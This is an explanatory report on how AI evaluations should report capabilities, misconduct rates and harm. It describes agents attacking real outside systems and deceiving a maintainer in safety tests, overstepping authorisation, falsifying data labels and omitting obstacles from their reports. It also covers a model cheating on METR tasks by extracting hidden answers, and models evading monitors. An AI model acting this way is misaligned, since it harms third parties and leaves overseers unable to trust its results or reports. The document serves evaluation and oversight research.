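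It is also unclear whether Astra believed the targets were real. It often considered that they might be simulated, and if it attacks only when it correctly concludes that they are, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would act against real systems. However, AISI points out that in earlier incidents other developers' models wrongly described parts of the real world as simulated before acting against them. A model that attacks only targets it believes are simulated is still dangerous if it can't reliably tell them from real ones.

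To turn any of these figures into a deployment rate, evaluators need to know how often the situation comes up:

deployment rate = sum over situations of (share of tasks in which the situation arises × chance that the model then acts)

AISI's test estimates the second factor for one situation. Suppose agents do ten million tasks a day and Astra would attack in 29.2% of the cases that resemble the test. If one task in 100,000 resembles it, there would be about 29 attempted attacks a day. If only one in a billion does, there would be about one a year. The test doesn't measure how common such tasks are, and classifiers and monitoring would stop some of the attempts in either case.

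### The release that OpenAI held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal in an interview that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (reported in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model was also worse than its predecessor at accurately telling users what it had done.

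OpenAI's stated reason was therefore the model's conduct, not a new ability. A capability threshold could not have produced this decision by itself, because GPT-6 Astra had already reached the Critical level in cybersecurity and OpenAI had released it with safeguards. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a tradeoff between persistence and restraint. The new model was less inclined to give up on hard tasks, but it sometimes carried on without asking. This tradeoff is awkward for anyone selling agents, because customers want agents that get around obstacles, including some that were put there deliberately.

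Ability still mattered. An agent that exceeds its instructions is a nuisance if it can only edit spreadsheets, but a serious danger if it can break into hardened networks. In the combined risk estimate described earlier, ability largely determines how much harm a bad action could do, and the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra depended on how likely such an action was.

OpenAI may have had other motives too. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* notes that Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop the company from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and that a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents was due that week. It also reports that OpenAI meant to keep the base model and train it further.

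OpenAI did release a later Astra model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The company published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* on November 17, 2026, and the commentator thezvi quotes the main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement, so greater ability did not prevent the release. It did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

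That fault sounds similar to one of those that held back GPT-6.1. Perhaps it was milder this time, or OpenAI thought its stronger safeguards made up for it. Outsiders can't check, because neither Rai nor Mint gives GPT-6.1's failure rate or the limit it missed. The episode shows that a leading developer will hold back a model over its conduct, but not that the developer has a fixed standard for conduct like its thresholds for capabilities.

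### Anecdotes, controls and existence proofs

Most evidence about severe unauthorized action comes from scenarios that researchers built to provoke it, and some people doubt that such scenarios are good science. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers didn't intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. Ape researchers reported striking individual episodes and read human meanings into them. Summerfield and colleagues think that work on scheming repeats these mistakes. They say it relies on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, and attributes intentions to models without a clear theory of what would count as having them.

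Defenders of constructed scenarios reply that one clear instance refutes the claim that a model never does something. If a developer says that its agent will not attack outsiders, a single attack disproves this, even without a control group.

The reply is correct, and it matters because people rely on such claims. AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving real people, because it wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. One run was enough to show that they did. The finding also doesn't depend on the agent's intent, since the maintainer received malicious code whether the agent was scheming, confused, or convinced that it was in a game.

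But the instance has to be clear, and often it isn't. In another incident that OpenAI describes, the security company Irregular told models that they had no internet access and gave them a fictional target to attack. The target's name happened to match a real domain, a configuration error had left the internet connected, and a model broke into the real site without permission. The incident is poor evidence that the model will exceed its instructions, because as far as it could tell, it was following them.

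An existence proof is also very weak evidence of how often a behavior occurs or what causes it, so the complaint about controls applies there. Some newer tests do have controls. AISI's comparison of 60 in 499 with 2 in 500 is a controlled experiment on the effect of clearer instructions. Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task, and the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained what harm false labels would do, and Astra falsified none. At the original rate there would have been about 34 cases, so the difference is not due to chance. Neither experiment reveals a motive, but developers can use both because they show what changes the behavior.

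Zero failures in a constructed test are harder to interpret. OpenAI planted tempting targets around a set of very hard hacking problems and counted how often models attacked them. Sol did so 55.4% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this doesn't show Astra would respect every boundary, and AISI's test bears the warning out:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on planted targets during hard hacking problems (OpenAI) | 55.4% | 0% |
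| Working around a warning in office work (OpenAI) | 64% | 19% |
| Misaligned outcomes in adversarial office tasks, default setup (OpenAI) | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Serious misconduct flags in simulated coding traffic (OpenAI) | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Supply-chain attacks in simulated hacking tasks (AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The first and last tests measure much the same behavior, an attack outside the assigned task by an agent stuck on a hard hacking problem, yet they rank the two models in opposite orders. This makes it hard to read either percentage as a measure of a general tendency to overstep. Sol's rates in the table range from about one in 740 to nearly two in three. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues argue that a single propensity score depends on the mix of situations in the test and often has little connection to situations with real consequences.

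*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI has trained away particular failures without fixing their cause. It points out that Astra's lead over Sol is huge in some constructed tests but only about twofold in simulated coding traffic. The post's explanation is possible, but OpenAI says it didn't build training environments to target the planted-target test, and it created two of its other tests after Astra's training had ended.

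False alarms are another possible explanation. If 20 of each model's serious flags in the coding traffic were grader mistakes, the counts would fall from 34 to 14 for Astra and from 73 to 53 for Sol, leaving Sol with nearly four times as many as Astra. The post is also wrong that minor flags were almost equally common. They occurred in 13.6% of Astra's tasks and 19.5% of Sol's.

Another LessWrong post, *GPT-6 Astra*, objects to drawing broad conclusions about alignment from counts on mundane tasks. The objection is fair for rare and severe conduct, since 54,218 ordinary coding tasks provide very little evidence about it. It is less fair for everyday overreach, such as using a credential without asking. Customers will encounter that kind of misconduct far more often, so it is useful to know that it fell by about half.

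### Testing the tests against real traffic

To find out how informative constructed scenarios are, researchers need to measure the same behavior in the same models, both in those scenarios and in realistic agent traffic. OpenAI's results come closest to this so far, but its traffic sample came from its own employees, and the flags cover 11 categories of misconduct, while most of the constructed tests cover one or two.

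OpenAI could do better with data it should already have. Since Astra's release, it has monitored all of the model's tool-using work for misalignment, including work for outside customers. It could count how often agents encounter the situations that the constructed tests imitate, such as a task that seems impossible, a blocked action, or an unanswered request for permission, and how often they overstep in each. If a situation arises once in 100,000 tasks, 100 million tasks would include about 1,000 examples, enough to estimate a 29% overstepping rate to within about three percentage points.

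With such counts for several models, researchers could check whether the constructed tests rank the models correctly. If they did, developers could use them as a quick warning before release, even if the percentages were far too high. If the ranking were often wrong, the tests would still be useful for showing that a behavior can occur and finding what triggers it, but a developer shouldn't claim that one model is safer than another because it scored lower.

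The counts would be only as accurate as the monitoring. AISI's agents began overstepping on July 25, but AISI didn't notice until July 28, when its general security systems detected unusual data transfers. It had no monitor for the evaluation itself. AISI is now auditing older tests for similar behavior, so some past counts of zero may turn out to be wrong. Astra can also get past OpenAI's monitors when told to, which is another reason to treat the counts with caution.

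The most severe actions may be too rare for even excellent monitoring to record one before real damage is done. Developers would then have to judge the risk from lesser misconduct, assuming that a model that oversteps less in small ways will also overstep less in large ones. The results for Astra give some reason to doubt this. It overstepped less than Sol in OpenAI's office and coding tests, but it carried out AISI's simulated attack more than four times as often.

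## How results should be stated

AISI's very different figures for Astra showed how much a percentage can depend on the instructions and other test conditions, so a report has to state these conditions.

One valid success supports the claim that the model can do the task in the setup tested. A success isn't valid if the model recalled a published answer, exploited a bug in the grading or got the key step from the evaluators. A failure supports only the claim that the evaluators didn't find the capability with the effort they made. A rate should come with its population of inputs, the number of responses, the uncertainty interval, the grader, the product version and the date.

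### Four model sentences

These invented results show how a report could word each kind of finding:

- Ability found: "In June 2026, Model A (version 2.1, refusals removed) built a working exploit for the test browser in 4 of 20 attempts, each with a debugger and up to 50 million tokens. It can do this task in this setup."
- Ability not found: "Four security engineers spent six weeks trying to get Model B (version 1.3, refusals removed) to build the same exploit. It failed in all 300 final attempts. A team with more time, better tools or the means to retrain the model might succeed."
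- Harm rate measured: "From May 1 to 14, 2026, an automated grader flagged 24 of 200,000 randomly chosen responses in Model A's consumer app (version 2.0) for encouraging self-harm. That is 12 per 100,000, with a 95% interval of 8 to 18. Human reviewers agreed with 21 of the 24 flags."
- No harm seen: "The same grader flagged none of 30,000 independent responses from that traffic for helping with stalking. If it misses nothing, the true rate is probably below 1 in 10,000 (95% upper bound)."

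The first sentence shows that Model A can build the exploit, but not how reliably, since 4 successes in 20 attempts is compatible with a success rate from 6% to 44%. The second needs a description of the elicitation effort, which METR's elicitation declarations would supply, and a check on why the model failed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a summary of industry practice, tells developers to confirm whether a low score reflects limited ability, refusals or deliberate underperformance. If the evidence is mixed, evaluators should say that they can't rule the ability out, as OpenAI did with Astra in August.

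The bound in the last sentence depends on how many bad responses the grader catches. If it catches only 80% of them, the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 8,000.

Intervals matter for capability scores too. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian AI Safety Institute in July 2026, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. A second model with 87 correct answers may be no better. The institute also wants evaluators to state whether a test represents someone who tries once or someone who asks the same thing in hundreds of ways.

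Evaluators should choose the question before they see the results. Otherwise, they could measure 20 kinds of harm and report only the one that happened to fall. The UK AI Security Institute says the international network of government institutes agrees that evaluators need to specify what they are testing for before they develop or run a test.

### Four faulty statements, corrected

A high refusal rate does not show that a model cannot help an attacker. The rate describes one set of requests, and attackers can write others and keep trying. It also does not measure whether the answers they get would be useful. Instead of "The model refuses 99.9% of dangerous requests, so it cannot help an attacker," it is better to write, "The model refused 9,990 of 10,000 dangerous requests, each sent once and without rewording. With its refusals removed, it completed three of the five steps in our threat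 model."

A model's ability to deceive does not establish how often it deceives users. Any model that can play a bluffing game can deceive in some sense, so a customer learns very little from knowing that it can. Evaluators could write: "The model lied in 12 of 200 runs of a scenario that rewarded lying. In 100,000 randomly sampled user conversations from May, our grader flagged 30 for deception." Readers need both figures because they can't predict either one from the other.

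Finding no dangerous capabilities does not show that a model is safe. The testers may have missed an ability, and a model with no skill at making weapons can still give terrible advice to a suicidal user. The testers could write: "We did not find the ability to carry out these two attacks in six weeks of testing. We did not measure harm in ordinary use."

When the rate of harmful answers falls by half, the product harms half as many people only if use and severity stay the same. If the rate falls from 20 to 10 per 100,000 responses while use grows from one billion to two billion responses a day, the correct statement is that the rate halved but use doubled, so users still receive about 200,000 harmful answers a day.

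### One model with three time horizons

METR's 50% time horizon is how long a person would need to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had detected cheating by Sol at a higher rate than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The estimated horizon depended on how METR scored such attempts:

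| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The middle interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of what Sol can do.

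To see what each rule measures, suppose a model tries one long task ten times. It succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly three times and cheats five times.

- If cheating counts as failure, it scores 20%.
- If the evaluators leave out the cheating attempts, it scores 2 out of 5, or 40%.
- If cheating counts as success, it scores 70%.

If the model hadn't cheated in those five attempts, it might have succeeded in anywhere from none to all of them, so its success rate without cheating is between 20% and 70%. The 40% figure is a good estimate only if the model would have done as well in those five attempts as in the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck.

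The 20% figure combines ability with conduct, because a skilled model that often cheats can get the same score as a less skilled one that follows the rules. It is still the right figure for a customer who wants honest work. The 70% figure measures whether the model can get past the grader by any means. It would overstate the model's programming skill if stealing the answer is easier than doing the work, but it is close to what matters if the danger is an agent that defeats checks. The cheating rate, 50% here, describes conduct, and evaluators should report it next to the score. That rate applies only to the setup tested, since METR believes that prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat.

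A fair summary of METR's result is "In METR's June 2026 test, GPT-5.6 Sol completed tasks of about 11 hours half the time without detected cheating (95% interval 5 to 40 hours), but it cheated so often that the estimate may understate its ability."

METR judged that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, and that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR said it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI provided. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR says it changed no conclusions in response to their review, but it warned readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information. Readers need this kind of disclosure, and the Canadian institute asks all evaluators for it.

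METR also found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misconduct was so visible, since this suggests OpenAI would detect worse tendencies too. If future models show much less misconduct, METR may become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. A claim that misconduct has fallen should therefore come with evidence of how much misconduct the monitoring catches.

### What STREAM asks for

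McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for how developers report benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Main things to report |
|---|---|
| Threat | Who might misuse the model and how; which scores would show that the ability is present or absent, and whether the evaluators set them beforehand; a sample question |
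| Test | Number and type of questions; how the evaluators wrote and checked the answer key; who or what graded the answers |
| Elicitation | Model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools and limits on computing |
| Performance | Suitable summary scores, usually the mean and the maximum; intervals; number of runs; results in other conditions |
| Comparison | Human scores, with the people's qualifications and time limits, or a reason for leaving them out |
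| Interpretation | The developer's conclusion, what evidence would have overturned it, how long staff had to consider the results, and any disagreements |

When evaluators decide in advance what scores will mean, they have to say how much a test can show. In one of STREAM's invented examples, a score below 60% on a fairly easy test is strong evidence that the model lacks the ability. A higher score is only weak evidence that the model has it, so the evaluators would have to test further.

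STREAM is right to ask for the number of runs, because the maximum score tends to rise with more runs. In another invented example, a model's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 47.3% and a standard deviation of 8.2 points. The best of ten runs would average about 60%, and the best of 100 about 68%, with no change in the model.

A report can meet every STREAM criterion and still describe a bad test or a dangerous model. McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM covers only the quality of reporting and shouldn't be used directly to judge whether a model is safe.

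In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed. All three failed to meet the same seven criteria. None gave a sample question, full details of elicitation, or concrete conditions that would have proved its conclusions wrong.

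One of their examples shows why such details matter. OpenAI tested o3 and the older o1 on virology questions that asked for a single correct option, and both scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later asked the models to select every correct option, and o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at troubleshooting in virology, but the easier format may have hidden the difference.

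### Results before and after safeguards

A report should also give separate results with and without safeguards. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* argues that the right response depends on both results. If a model has a dangerous ability but reliably refuses dangerous requests, the developer may be able to offer it through a restricted service, but has to protect the weights and stop customers from training the refusals away. If the model lacks the ability but complies with dangerous requests, it may be safe to release, though the developer needs better refusals before its next model. A model that has the ability and complies needs stronger safeguards before any release.

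The paper illustrated this with models from 2024, so its figures are now only of historical interest. On about 400 multiple-choice questions related to chemical weapons, GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70% to 75%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 45%. When asked 39 openly dangerous questions, GPT-4o complied with 50% of them and the other three models with 10% to 15%. GPT-4o and o1 therefore had similar knowledge but differed greatly in how often they would share it.

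These comparisons are rough, since 10% to 15% of 39 questions is only about four to six answers. The researchers also had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so they estimated knowledge from multiple-choice questions that the released models rarely refused.

One objection is that a developer needs only one good argument for safety. If the model can't do the dangerous thing, it can't be misused that way, whatever its refusal rate. The paper replies that the refusal rate still shows whether the developer's methods will be ready for a more capable model. That is a good reason to measure the rate, even though the safety of the current release may not depend on it. When a developer relies on refusals instead, the capability result is essential, because readers need to know what could happen if the refusals fail.

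### Severity and frequency in FUSE

A report on safeguards should also show how harmful the unblocked answers are. *FUSE*, published in September 2026, does this by reporting two numbers. The first is how often a model gives no usable answer to 200 technical questions about biology and chemistry, either because it refuses or the service returns nothing. The second is the average severity of the answers it gives, on a scale from 0 to 100. An automated judge scores how complete and practical the answers are, how easy the necessary resources would be to get, and how far the answers go beyond public sources.

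Severity alone can't distinguish a model that answers once in 1,000 requests from one that always answers. Frequency alone can't distinguish vague answers from working instructions. Multiplying the share of questions answered by the average severity gives what *FUSE* calls expected harm, but very different models can get similar products:

| Model | No usable answer | Severity when it answers | Expected harm | Expected harm if empty replies count as answers |
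|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 69.6 | 69.6 | 69.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10.5% | 77.1 | 69.0 | 75.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23.0% | 75.7 | 58.3 | 73.0 |

GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek have almost the same expected harm, but GPT-3.5 answers every request with somewhat milder content, while DeepSeek withholds some answers and gives more severe content when it does answer. An attacker who can keep asking would probably prefer DeepSeek.

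The fifth column, partly calculated from the paper's figures, assumes that the model would have answered wherever the service returned nothing, and that those answers would have been of average severity. Claude then loses most of its advantage, because only 3.5 of its 23 percentage points were written refusals. The fourth column is better for judging the service customers use, and the fifth is closer to what might happen if the filter failed.

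*FUSE*'s severity scores are not precise enough to compare models with similar scores. The average severity scores of the 12 models tested differ by only 8.6 points, while the judge, a GPT model, scored answers from GPT models 7.9 points higher than other judges did. The judge also scored harm 18.4 points higher on average than human experts did. The paper therefore uses the scores only to rank models, and even the ranking is unreliable when models are this close. The expected harm is also not a behavior rate for ordinary use, because the questions came from test sets, not users.

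### Details that might help attackers

Publishing everything about a test of a model's weapons capabilities would be reckless. The questions could contain dangerous information, and attackers could reuse a list of successful jailbreaks. Published questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which makes the test invalid for those models.

Most of what readers need, such as the product version, the number of attempts, the interval and the grader's error rate, gives an attacker little help. The Canadian institute suggests three levels of detail: a public account, a fuller one for trusted bodies such as governments, and complete findings for the developer. STREAM lets developers leave out sensitive details if they share those details with an independent party and include that party's statement in the report.

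The hardest result to report is that evaluators did not find an ability. To judge this claim, readers need to know exactly how the evaluators tried to bring the ability out, but those methods may also be the most useful to an attacker. In that case, the best available substitute for publishing the methods is a statement from an independent party, though it is less credible if the developer can veto it.

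*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* accepts, as a minimum, that a company may publish only whether a model crossed a threshold and share the rest with government institutes. This keeps the details private, but readers can't tell how far the model was from the threshold. Developers could at least publish that distance in broad bands.

Reports sometimes omit details for reasons unrelated to security. The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* treats every missing field in a report as something the developer made no claim about. If the developer doesn't say whether safeguards were on, readers shouldn't assume either answer.

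### Whether two kinds of number confuse people

Critics could also object that the public will not understand a report that gives both a capability finding and a harm rate. Even one number is easy to misread. For example, eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that a time horizon does not measure how long a model runs without stopping.

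Leaving out one of the numbers would add to the confusion, because people would use the other to answer both questions. A parent who reads that a chatbot "crossed a biological threshold" might think it is unsafe for homework, and an official who reads that it gives harmful answers in 0.01% of chats might think it is useless to terrorists. A plain question above each number would help: "What could a determined attacker get from this model?" and "How often do ordinary users get a harmful answer?"

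Researchers could test this cheaply by giving some readers one number and others both, then asking each group whether the model is suitable for a school and whether its weights need strong protection. If readers with both numbers did no better, developers should change the presentation before dropping either number.

### Whether the two can share one score

Averaging a harm rate with a capability result can hide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. For example, a rating agency might give each model two scores out of 100. The everyday score is 100 minus the number of harmful answers per 100,000 chats. The weapons score is 100 minus the percentage of weapons tasks the model can do, and the danger threshold is 50% of tasks.

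| | Harmful answers per 100,000 | Weapons tasks completed | Everyday score | Weapons score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30 | 40% | 70 | 60 | 65 |
| New model | 5 | 60% | 95 | 40 | 67.5 |

The new model crossed the threshold by gaining the ability to help with weapons, but its overall safety rating rose because it also gave ordinary users fewer bad answers. That improvement does not protect those users from the model's new ability to help with weapons.

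Giving the weapons score more weight doesn't solve the problem, because any fixed weighting lets a large enough gain in one score offset some loss in the other. In this example, the new model still gets the better rating unless the weapons score has more than about 56% of the weight, and that cutoff would be different with other numbers.

Evaluators can combine the two results into one number if they first convert both to the same unit, such as expected deaths per year. But the conversion relies on the guesses about attackers described earlier, so evaluators should report each factor alongside the total. For a release decision, checking the threshold first is simpler. If the model has crossed it, the developer has to show that the model's safeguards are adequate, however low its everyday harm rate is. The harm rate can then help the developer choose between models that pass this check.
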